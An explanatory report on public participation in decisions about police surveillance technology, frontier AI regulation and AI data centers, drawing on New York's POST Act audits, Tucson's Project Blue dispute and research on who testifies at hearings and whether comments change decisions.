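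The audit looked more closely at two technologies. The facial recognition policy cited a federal study as evidence that human reviewers can correct the software's errors. The inspector general requested the study and found that it had not examined human reviewers. Police were also editing photos before running searches, sometimes in Microsoft Paint, without written guidelines or a log of each change. A badly altered photo can lead to a match with the wrong person.

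The second was software for searching social media. The policy said that officers saw only what was public or what a user's privacy settings allowed. That was accurate, but it omitted that officers could get past those settings with fake accounts that their targets accepted as friends. Police kept no history of investigators' searches, so they could not check for misuse.

Public commenters could not have uncovered most of this, because they had only the draft policies, while the inspector general could interview the officers who ran the systems and ask for documents.

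The inspector general concluded that police had "largely complied" with the act but that the act required too little. *Above the Law?* (2021), a critical report on the same policies, argued that police had failed to meet even that low standard in both the drafts and the final versions. The inspector general agreed with the critics about grouping tools together, but the inspector general's reading is more convincing on most other points, because the act required information on ten subjects and police supplied something on each.

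A later audit by the inspector general's office, OIG-NYPD, covered police drones. Police had flown more than 4,000 drone missions in a year, and in July 2024 they began sending drones to some emergency calls. Their policy still listed a single technical unit as the drones' operator, although other units were flying them. Police accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations.

The NYPD had been much less willing to accept the first audit's 15 recommendations. In March 2023 it was still rejecting more than 93 percent of them, or 14, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Welcomes OIG Findings That NYPD Breaks Surveillance Law* (2023).

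### The 2025 amendments

The council then wrote many of the rejected recommendations into law. It passed several bills in April 2025, and they took effect that May without the mayor's signature.

The main law, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025), requires a separate policy for each technology that differs in function, such as cameras on autonomous robots. Police must name the manufacturer and product unless that would endanger people or interfere with an investigation, in which case they must publicly explain why. They must also name every outside body with access to the data and discuss whether the technology itself, and not just the policy, could harm some groups more than others. They must record each time they give data to federal immigration agencies, except for some joint task forces on criminal cases.

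The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires police to give investigators a full list of their surveillance technologies on request and to report changes to the list twice a year. Another bill requires biannual audits of police facial recognition, with the results posted online, according to the Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025).

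The police reissued their existing policies on February 4, 2026, around the end of the 270 days the law allowed. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2026) tracks what happened to the 15 recommendations from the first audit.

| Status | Before the 2026 update | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 0 | 6 |
| Partially implemented | 0 | 3 |
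| Accepted in principle | 2 | 2 |
| Under consideration | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected | 11 | 3 |

This is unusually clear evidence that legal duties change an agency's behavior more than recommendations do. The recommendations hardly changed in three years, and the inspector general's arguments had persuaded police to drop only a few of their objections. Once the council made the recommendations legal duties with a deadline, police carried out most of them at least in part.

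The facial recognition policy changed more in this round than it had after the comments. This table compares the 2021 policy with NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Not named | DataWorks Plus and Idemia |
| Altering a photo before a search | No rule | Only brightness, cropping and rotation |
| Photos from sealed arrests | Not mentioned | Not in the collection that police search |
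| Searching photos outside the police collection | Needs approval from either of two senior officials | Needs approval from three |
| Crimes covered | Any | Any |

The new rule on altering photos responds directly to the audit. It is unclear whether officers follow the rule, because police have accepted the recommendation to audit their own facial recognition searches but have not yet fully carried it out.

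The amendments did little for people who want to comment. The police commissioner still only has to "consider" what they write. The police web page lists 41 policies, and for 36 of them the listed comment period closed in February 2021. Only the policy on a tool called Transaction Intercept lists a more recent one, which ended in January 2026. Police split the other four off from older policies, and the page shows no comment period for them. Digidog finally has its own policy, which is one of these four, but the public apparently had no formal chance to respond to it.

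The law may allow this because it required police to "update and publish" their existing policies but did not expressly call for another round of comments.

Police also still reject the recommendation that would have given outsiders a regular part in the process. It called for a working group of police, council members or their appointees, and experts from community organizations to suggest changes to the policies. The group would only have advised, as Oakland's commission does. Police also rejected a process for minors and their parents to appeal being listed in the database of alleged gang members, though they agreed to explain more about the database.

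The other two rejected recommendations were that police hand over the data rules in their contracts with vendors, even though Local Law 54 now requires much the same thing. Police may be complying with the law while still objecting to the recommendation, or they may not be handing the rules over. The cheapest recommendation, to issue a press release when a comment period opens, was still under consideration more than three years after the inspector general made it.

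### Federal agencies and two White House memos

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a general duty to consult people about AI. Its memo M-24-10 set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. For uses that affect rights, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and ask for public feedback where appropriate. They could do this through usability tests, customer surveys, requests for comments or public meetings. Each agency then decided for itself, based on the feedback, whether a system would do more harm than good, and was not supposed to use the system if it would.

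The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. The new memo keeps a consultation step but describes it as feedback from end users and the public, and no longer specifically mentions affected communities.

The difference matters most when the people who use a system are not the people it is used on. Mobile Fortify, for example, is an app that lets immigration officers try to identify someone by pointing a phone at the person's face. The officers are the end users, and the people they scan count only as part of the public, so an agency could gather plenty of feedback on the app's speed and ease of use without hearing from any of the people scanned. The 2024 memo would not have guaranteed that those people were consulted either. It recognized that consulting the targets of an investigation may be impractical and suggested consulting a representative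 group instead.

Both memos let agencies skip the consultation step in some cases. An agency's chief AI officer can decide that a particular use does not meet the definition, even if the memo presumes that type of use is covered. The same official can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The 2025 memo also exempts limited pilot programs. Some of these exceptions have good reasons, since a public notice about a fraud detection system could teach people how to evade it, but the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants the system.

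Agencies also have to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The first government-wide inventory under the 2024 memo listed more than 1,700 uses, marked 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, and had a field for how the agency had consulted people. The inventories are a useful starting point for journalists and lawyers, but a poor measure of the public's influence. Agencies fill in the field themselves, and an entry can show that a usability test or public meeting took place without showing what people said or whether the agency changed anything.

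### What a comment duty can do without a veto

Public comments in New York changed little directly. The requirement that police publish their policies had more effect, because it made them state claims that others could test, such as those about AI and human reviewers. Without the published policies, the inspector general would have had much less to check.

The process also contributed to legislation. Groups that had helped draft the POST Act complained in interviews with the inspector general that the policies did not say which vendors police used, who could get the data or whether the technology affected some groups of people more than others. The 2025 law requires the policies to cover all three. The advocacy groups failed to persuade the police in 2021 but got much of what they wanted from the council four years later. Their comments to the police probably mattered least, since the audits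 gave council members specific defects to fix and the groups could also lobby the council directly.

Lawsuits are a weaker option in New York because the POST Act, as amended, lacks the clause in Oakland's ordinance that lets residents sue. That may be why the Legal Aid Society took its complaint to the inspector general. Defense lawyers can still use a published policy. Under the facial recognition policy, for example, police must not arrest someone until an investigator has found other evidence against them, so a lawyer can ask what that evidence was. But a breach of an internal policy does not usually get a case dismissed.

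Comments carry more legal weight when a federal agency writes a formal regulation, because a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored serious objections. Studies of comments on those rules therefore examine agencies under a stronger duty than either White House memo imposes. The memos give the public no comparable way to challenge an agency that consults badly, and they are also easier to change. New York's police had to follow the POST Act once the council passed it, while the White House replaced M-24-10 about a year after issuing it, without a vote in Congress.

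## Frontier models and the data centers that run them

New York's police must take public comments before they use a new surveillance technology. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no similar duty, even though a new model can reach millions of people the day it is released. The public does get hearings on many of the data centers that run these models, and opponents have used those hearings to stop dozens of projects.

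### What the laws require before a release

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already set duties for frontier developers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The California, New York and EU laws do not require developers to consult the public before a release. The Illinois law probably doesn't either, because it largely follows the other two states' laws and mainly adds an audit.

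California's law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

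The report can come out at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. Developers must give people a way to contact them but don't have to reply. People can also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

The law keeps some of the most useful information private. Large developers regularly summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, but the public records law does not cover these summaries or the incident reports. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, because a report could describe a weakness that others might exploit. But it means residents know even less about these systems than San Diego's privacy board knew about plate readers.

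SB 53 also overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore probably could not require a hearing on such risks before a developer releases a model. It could probably still require a council vote before its own police used a product built on a frontier model, because that rule would apply to a city department, not the developer.

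New York comes closest to requiring a permit. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law sets no safety test for accepting it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments and signed them in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law omits that ban and expressly gives residents no right to sue.

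Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which California and New York do not. The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York City, an inspector general found problems that public commenters could not have found, so audits may do more than a comment period would. But the auditors will serve the state's purposes rather than those of residents who want a say.

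| Law | What developers must publish | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used to train the model | Without undue delay, for models that pose systemic risk |

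The EU AI Act requires developers whose models pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and notify the European Commission. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These duties involve only the company and regulators.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is closer to the impact reports in American surveillance ordinances. Article 27 requires it of public bodies, and some private ones, before they first use certain high-risk systems. These organizations must describe who the system will affect, how it might harm them and how people can complain. They send the results to a regulator and do not have to hold a hearing. The requirement applies to the organization using the system, not to the developer of a general-purpose model.

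The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organizations to involve representatives of the affected people and give them six weeks to respond. The final Act only says, in its introductory recitals, that organizations "could" involve them. A welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably need an assessment, but the AI Act would not give benefit recipients even the advisory role they had under Dutch law. The duty to carry out assessments was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it.

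### Who wrote Europe's code of practice

The EU did consult outsiders on the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission organized the drafting of a code of practice that explains how companies can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission first held an open consultation, which drew about 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the drafting process, including developers, academics, copyright holders and members of civil society groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote three drafts, published between November 2024 and March 2025. They took written comments on each draft and released the final code in July 2025, more than two months late. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, and this short deadline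 favored organizations with staff to spare.

The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to address. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that they only had to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Under the final code, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify a model's systemic risks. But every signatory has to assess only four specific risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The objections probably reversed part of the third draft's change, though it's hard to separate the groups' influence from the legislators'.

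The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions online. There was a case for the separate workshops, because the developers would have to implement the code and knew what was technically possible. They also had more bargaining power, since the code would have been almost useless if the largest developers had all refused to sign. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out during the drafting, and the work continued without it.

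The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Groups representing authors and other copyright holders thought the final text did too little to protect their work.

Outsiders helped decide what a company has to assess and document, but they get no say when the company applies those rules to a particular model. Signatories send their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

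### Public input that companies chose to seek

Some developers have consulted the public without being legally required to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They trained an experimental model on the results. It showed less bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of knowledge and math. Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to train its Claude 3 models.

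OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 about how its models should behave and changed parts of its published guidelines. In both cases the public influenced a model's behavior, which none of the laws above guarantees. But each company chose the questions and decided which answers to use, and neither asked the public whether to release a model.

### How Tucson refused Project Blue

Local governments have more power over data centers because the buildings need land, water and electricity. Project Blue, a planned data center campus on 290 acres southeast of Tucson, Arizona, needed all three. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell the land for the project, which Beale Infrastructure was developing. Non-disclosure agreements had hidden many details from residents. In one, the county had promised to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for five years, according to AZ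 Luminaria, a local news site.

The developer also wanted the city of Tucson to annex the land so that the project could use city water. This put the city council in a strong position, since it could block the annexation just by declining. The city's slides for its *Project Blue Community Meeting* (2025) list a water demand of 1,910 acre-feet a year (about 620 million gallons) for the finished campus and 440 acre-feet for the first phase.

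About 1,000 people came to that meeting on August 4, CALÓ News reported. Two days later the council voted unanimously to end the negotiations and take the annexation off the agenda for its next meeting. Mayor Regina Romero told residents that they had "spoken out loudly and clearly", according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). Council member Paul Cunningham worried that the city could not guarantee households wouldn't pay for some of the new power supply. Others criticized the secrecy.

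Public opposition is the most convincing explanation for the vote. City staff had already sent the council a draft development agreement, so the city had been seriously considering the project. Unlike in some of the other cases, no crash or court ruling intervened. The secrecy was a local scandal, but it mattered because it made residents angrier. If the developer had not needed the council's consent, the meeting probably would not have been enough.

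### How the developer went around the council

The council's vote did not stop Project Blue. The original sale depended on annexation, according to the City of Tucson's fact page *Project Blue*. But Beale said this condition protected the buyer, and the buyer waived it. The county had already rezoned the land, so the project could go ahead outside the city limits. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that Beale gave up city water and switched to a closed-loop air cooling system, which recirculates the same water. Amazon then withdrew.

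The project still needed electricity, and on December 3, 2025, the state's utility regulators voted 4–1 to approve a power agreement, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Myers Confirms TEP Customers Protected from Data Center Cost Shift* (2025). Opponents had traveled to Phoenix to object. The state attorney general appealed the approval in court, arguing that the agreement unlawfully let the utility and the developer set rates between themselves.

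The county's health board had also tried to slow the process, voting unanimously to recommend that supervisors use an ordinance on heavy users of water and power before they made a final decision. A county lawyer replied that there was no time for a public health analysis before the land sale closed (AZ Luminaria's *Pima County rejects health review as Project Blue land sale nears closing* (2025)). Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, said that blocking the sale would almost certainly land the county in court. The county had been under contract for about five months when the health board gave its advice.

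On December 16 the supervisors voted 3–2 for an agreement on the developer's commitments, which include air cooling, $15 million in community donations, and "commercially reasonable efforts" to match the project's energy use with renewable power. An independent verifier will check the energy commitment each year. Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted no, called the agreement a "press release with an exit door", according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue* (2025).

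This table compares the plan that the city turned down with the project that went ahead.

| | Plan before the city's refusal | Project after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Water | Air, with a closed loop |
| Yearly water use | 1,910 acre-feet when complete | 17 to 22 acre-feet expected, permits for 96.5 |
| Source of water | City supply, with treated wastewater in the long term | Groundwater from two wells |
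| Expected operator | Amazon Web Services | None announced as of December 2025 |

If the developer's estimate is right, the refusal cut the project's water use by about 99 percent. The permits would allow more than four times that estimate, but even the full amount is about 5 percent of the original demand. This is one of the largest changes public opposition produced in these cases, and the opponents wanted no data center at all.

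It also had drawbacks. Air cooling usually takes more electricity than water cooling, and electricity was the other main complaint. The new supply is groundwater, whereas the city had planned to use treated wastewater in the long run. Under the city's draft agreement, the developer would also have paid to replace more water than it used. County chair Rex Scott said that some terms in the county's agreement had been meant for the city's, and that the refusal left the county to secure the developer's promises itself (Scott (2025), in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement*).

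The city's control over its water did not end the dispute. In the spring of 2026, the city discovered that a contractor had been trucking city water to the site to control dust. The city manager demanded that the developer give back two acre-feet of water credits, and the city revoked the contractor's water meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, which the contractor blamed on the loss of the meter, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

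Workers have since cleared the site and drilled the wells. The developer now says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). In December 2025 it had expected operations to begin in 2027. Later problems with water and dust may explain some of the delay, so the council's vote was probably not the only cause.

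Project Blue also changed how the county handles later proposals. In September 2025 the supervisors adopted rules on non-disclosure agreements and a fuller review of large projects, and they later widened both. The review is advisory and now applies to projects that would use about 7.5 million gallons of water a month or need a high-voltage substation. Project Blue is currently estimated to use about half a million gallons a month, far below the water threshold, but its power needs would probably still trigger a review.

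### How often communities refuse

The news site Heatmap counted two American data center projects canceled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators. Some of the rise reflects the larger number of proposals. But Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reported that cancellations quadrupled in 2025 while data centers' electricity use grew by about 22 percent. Electricity use is an imperfect comparison because it measures data centers already running, while the cancellations concern proposed ones.

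The numbers for 2026 depend heavily on who is counting.

| Period in 2026 | Source | Projects | Estimated value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The first figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which also used Data Center Watch's numbers, and the third from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the table does not show a steady decline. By Relae's measure, the number of stopped projects rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later.

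Relae's figures are the most useful here because they show who stopped the projects. Elected or appointed local bodies blocked 11 of the 16, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are harder to interpret. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that one developer blamed zoning changes for dropping a 250-megawatt project that had also drawn petitions and protests.

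These figures leave out approvals over the same period, so they do not give a refusal rate. They can also overstate the effect of a refusal. Someone counting in August 2025 could reasonably have listed Project Blue as blocked, but it is now under construction.

### States that tighten or override local review

Many governments now act before a developer proposes anything. Montgomery County, Maryland, unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium on permits for large data centers, defined as those needing at least 25 megawatts (S&P Global, 2026). *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes such pauses as a way for officials to gain time to write rules on land use, water and electricity. At hearings during a moratorium, residents argue about general rules instead of a nearly finished deal. Pima County's health board became involved only at that later stage, which was too late.

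Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums on data centers in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. New York has since begun a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that major cloud and AI companies use. The moratorium protects towns that do not want these facilities, but it also prevents other towns from choosing to host them.

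In 2025, West Virginia barred counties and cities from applying their zoning and other local rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". Residents can still speak at local meetings, but local officials have no power to refuse these projects. Arizona did not need to override Tucson, because state regulators controlled the power agreement and the well permits, and the county controlled the land. The Uptime Institute has observed that national governments are also increasingly in conflict with local authorities over data centers.

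### What a refusal controls

Refusing a data center limits where a company can build its computers, but not what the company does with them. A model that runs in Virginia or Texas can answer a question from Tucson, and Tucson's police could buy software that relies on it.

The commitments in Pima County's agreement cover cooling, energy and donations. They don't restrict what kinds of AI can run on the site, and the supervisors approved them without knowing who the operator would be. Cano wanted the county to insist on knowing. Even if it had insisted, questions about how the operator tests its models or who buys them would have had little to do with water or zoning.

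Refusals could still affect AI development indirectly. If enough places refused data centers, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, and companies might train fewer large models or release them later. But a developer turned away in one place can look for another, and governments elsewhere may want the tax revenue. While Project Blue is under construction, Elon Musk is planning a $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, in neighboring Cochise County. The campus faces questions about power and water at a hearing on December 9 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

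## Who attends public hearings and whether testimony changes decisions

In San Diego and Milwaukee, nearly everyone who testified opposed the police technology under discussion. Councils have to decide how well such speakers represent the rest of the city. Researchers have compared speakers with other residents, mostly in studies of housing hearings and ordinary council meetings. They have also tried to measure whether testimony changes officials' decisions, which is much harder.

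### Who speaks

Massachusetts requires local boards to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record speakers' names and addresses. In *Who Participates in Local Government*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used the minutes to identify 3,123 people who spoke about housing proposals at planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. They matched 2,580 of these speakers to the state's voter file.

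In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed 25,414 city council meetings held in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024 and matched speakers to voter and property records. They found that about one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year.

| | Boston-area speakers | Other voters there | California speakers | Other voters there |
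|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | No data | No data | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | One town only | One town only | 74% | 70% |

Speakers were older, more often male and, in California, much more often white. Boston-area speakers had voted in about half of recent elections, compared with 27 percent for other voters. The evidence on homeownership is thinner. Einstein and colleagues checked property records only for the 85 speakers in Arlington, where renters made up 39 percent of the town but 22 percent of the speakers. In California, the gap was only four points.

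About three-quarters of the California speakers appeared only once, but the rest accounted for 62 percent of all appearances. Both studies compare speakers with registered voters, so they can't show how often noncitizens speak, which is a serious gap for disputes over surveillance and immigration enforcement.

Commenters differed from voters more in opinion than in age or sex. At the Boston-area hearings, 63 percent of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15 percent supported it. In a 2010 referendum, 56 percent of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. Even in Cambridge, where 80 percent of voters supported the law, only 40 percent of comments favored the new housing. The comparison is imperfect because a person can support affordable housing in general and still dislike a particular building.

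Older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, so a board that drew a representative mix of ages might still hear mostly from opponents. Einstein and colleagues attribute the opponents' majority to who gains and who loses. A new building brings traffic and noise to a few neighbors, while the benefits of more housing are spread thinly, partly among people who don't live in the town yet. The law adds to the imbalance by requiring towns to mail notices to the owners of nearby property.

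Speakers can still represent people who don't resemble them. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle before and after they used an AI tool that finds and summarizes real comments from council meetings. The share who agreed that public commenters advocate for issues that they, the respondents, care about rose from 49 to 62 percent. The sample is small, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers, who had built the tool. But a council that ignores speakers because they are older and whiter than the city's population may be ignoring views that many other residents share.

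### What remote access changed

Letting people comment by phone or video should help those who can't get to city hall. Of the 115 California cities in Martin and Venugopal's study, 96 offered this at some point during the pandemic, and 61 of them later stopped. City clerks often gave reasons unrelated to attendance, such as an expired software contract or pranksters disrupting a meeting. Martin and Venugopal could therefore compare cities that had ended remote comment with cities that had not yet ended it.

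They estimated that ending remote access cut the number of public speakers by 1.8 per meeting, from a pre-pandemic average of about 16, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33). They write in the abstract that ending it "reduces the number of speakers", which is more definite than the result justifies. They also found no clear change in the overall mix of speakers.

The averages may hide opposite effects in different cities. Where speakers had been older, their average age fell by 3.6 years after remote access ended. Where speakers had been younger, it rose by 5.9 years, although that estimate is less certain. This may be because older people with limited mobility dropped out in the first group of cities and people with jobs or children dropped out in the second.

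Online meetings in the Boston-area towns drew much the same kind of people as in-person meetings. This suggests that travel and time are only part of what keeps people away. People also need to know that a decision is coming and believe that speaking is worth the trouble.

### A nearly unanimous room in a divided city

Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, and half want to keep the police department's license plate readers while half want to remove them. Opponents feel strongly, so one in 500 comes to the hearing, compared with one supporter in 10,000. The council hears from 100 opponents and five supporters, so about 95 percent of the speakers oppose the license plate readers, although only half of the city's adults do.

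The arithmetic behind this is simple:

opponents per supporter in the room = opponents per supporter in the city × how many times likelier an opponent is to attend

In the example, that is 20 = 1 × 20. The council can count the people in the room, but it doesn't know either number on the right, so the same 105 speakers could come from very different cities.

| How likely an opponent is to attend, compared with a supporter | Share of residents who oppose the cameras |
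|---|---|
| Equally likely | 95% |
| 5 times as likely | 80% |
| 20 times as likely | 50% |
| 40 times as likely | 33% |

In the Boston area, about 4.3 comments opposed new housing for every one that supported it, while the referendum drew about 0.8 votes against the affordable housing law for every vote in favor. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that opponents were roughly five and a half times as likely as supporters to speak. The true figure is probably lower, since more people would oppose a specific building than the law.

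If the same figure applied to the plate reader hearing, about 78 percent of residents would oppose the cameras, so lopsided turnout can still be a sign of majority opposition. But attendance also depends on who is organizing, and one email to a campaign's mailing list can change the ratio overnight, so the council would have no good reason to apply a figure from housing.

The council can safely conclude that at least 100 people cared enough to give up an evening, and it knows their reasons. It may decide that serious harm to a few people outweighs a mild preference among many. It can also check their factual claims, which are worth checking no matter how many people make them. At the Boston-area hearings, for example, an engineer criticized a developer's traffic study and stormwater analysis, and neighbors described water in their basements.

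A random survey would give the council a better estimate of public opinion. However, many respondents would know little about plate readers, while some of the speakers at the hearing would have read the contract.

### Influence or agreement

If a planning commission rejects a building after 20 neighbors speak against it, the neighbors may have persuaded the commissioners, or the building may have been so badly designed that the commissioners would have rejected it anyway. Any study that compares testimony with decisions has to account for both possibilities.

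In San Francisco, developers need the Planning Commission's permission to depart from the zoning rules. The political scientist Alexander Sahn counted the comments for and against each proposal and compared them with the commission's votes. *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, reports that he collected about 42,500 comments and found personal records for roughly half of the commenters. An earlier draft of his study covered 963 hearings and 9,701 agenda items between 1998 and 2022, according to the group's *Stacking the Deck* (2022).

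In Sahn's data, projects with more favorable comments were more likely to win approval. The commission's decisions matched the views of white commenters and neighborhood groups more closely than those of other racial groups and pro-housing groups. These correlations do not establish that the comments caused the decisions. Commissioners might listen more to white speakers, or might already share their views.

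Some influence also happens before anyone testifies. In an interview with the Metropolitan Abundance Project (2024), which also supports more housing, Sahn said that developers probably talk to neighborhood groups and try to address their concerns before the hearing. A project changed in this way might then pass unopposed, and the data would not show the groups' influence. He also said that the commission seldom blocked projects outright and more often delayed them or obtained changes, such as a smaller building or a benefit for the neighborhood.

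That could help explain why council votes are rarely close. In the California transcripts, 87 percent of votes were unanimous and about 1 percent of proposals that reached a vote failed. Public safety items followed the same pattern. San Diego's 5–3 vote to keep its license plate readers in 2025 was therefore unusual. Staff may also hold back proposals they expect the council to reject, as police may do under a surveillance ordinance.

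Researchers could distinguish testimony that sways officials from testimony that matches their existing views if something unrelated to a proposal changed how many people came to speak. The timing of the end of remote comment in California was largely accidental, but the change shifted attendance by only a couple of speakers per meeting, probably too few to reveal an effect on votes. Martin and Venugopal leave the question of how comments sway votes to future work.

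### Comments on federal rules

Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft regulation and take comments before issuing a final rule. Researchers can compare the two versions, which makes the influence of comments somewhat easier to detect than the influence of testimony at a hearing that ends in a yes-or-no decision.

Yackee and Yackee analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House Office of Management and Budget had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups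 had.

Business groups may simply have better lawyers and more useful data. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes individuals as mostly sending mass comments with little new information, while organized interests use their comments to build a record for a later lawsuit. Their leverage comes as much from the threat of that lawsuit as from the comments themselves.

Form letters seem to get less attention. Organizations ran 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned campaigns in its responses but cited them at lower rates than other comments. Public interest organizations generate most federal comments, and a few large groups dominate, according to Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*. Unlike housing testimony, these comments don't always lean toward opposition. Most commenters supported draft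 policies under the Obama administration and opposed them under Trump, reflecting the politics of the groups that recruited them.

Organizations also choose when to campaign, which can distort the results. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* points out that a group may launch a campaign where it already expects to win. The campaign would then look successful even if it had changed nothing. A group that campaigns mainly when it is losing would look weaker than it is.

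One way around this is to trace individual changes. *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of 25 corporate governance rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed and finalized between 2007 and 2023, along with more than 6,000 comment letters. The researchers identified the letters that the agency cited when it explained important changes, then checked whether each change matched what the letter had asked for. Over 95 percent of the letters from public companies took positions that favored management.

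This method ties a particular letter to a particular change, which counting comments can't do. But it relies on the agency's account of its own reasons, and an agency that had already decided to soften a rule could cite a letter that asked for the same thing.

The size of the requested change also matters. On rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised, according to *When Will They Listen*. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. New York's police followed much the same pattern when they revised their facial recognition policy in 2021. An agency can also propose more than it wants in the draft so that it has room to make concessions.

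### Repairing the hearing

Some critics think the standard hearing is the wrong way to consult the public. One of them, Lemar, argues that current zoning procedures fail to include underrepresented people, counter misinformation or separate useful comments from useless ones, according to a summary in an American Planning Association article. Inviting comments on a specific application also leads people to expect that officials will act on them, even though most commenters are existing homeowners. Sahn went further in a 2022 draft, suggesting that development may be "fundamentally unsuited" to a participatory process with many chances to say no.

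The best defense of public hearings is that, besides measuring opinion, they bring out local facts and make officials answer questions in public, as Milwaukee's police had to. Residents also seem to value them. In the Ann Arbor and Seattle survey, 72 percent agreed that public comment leads to better outcomes for residents, although only 28 percent felt that local government heard their voice.

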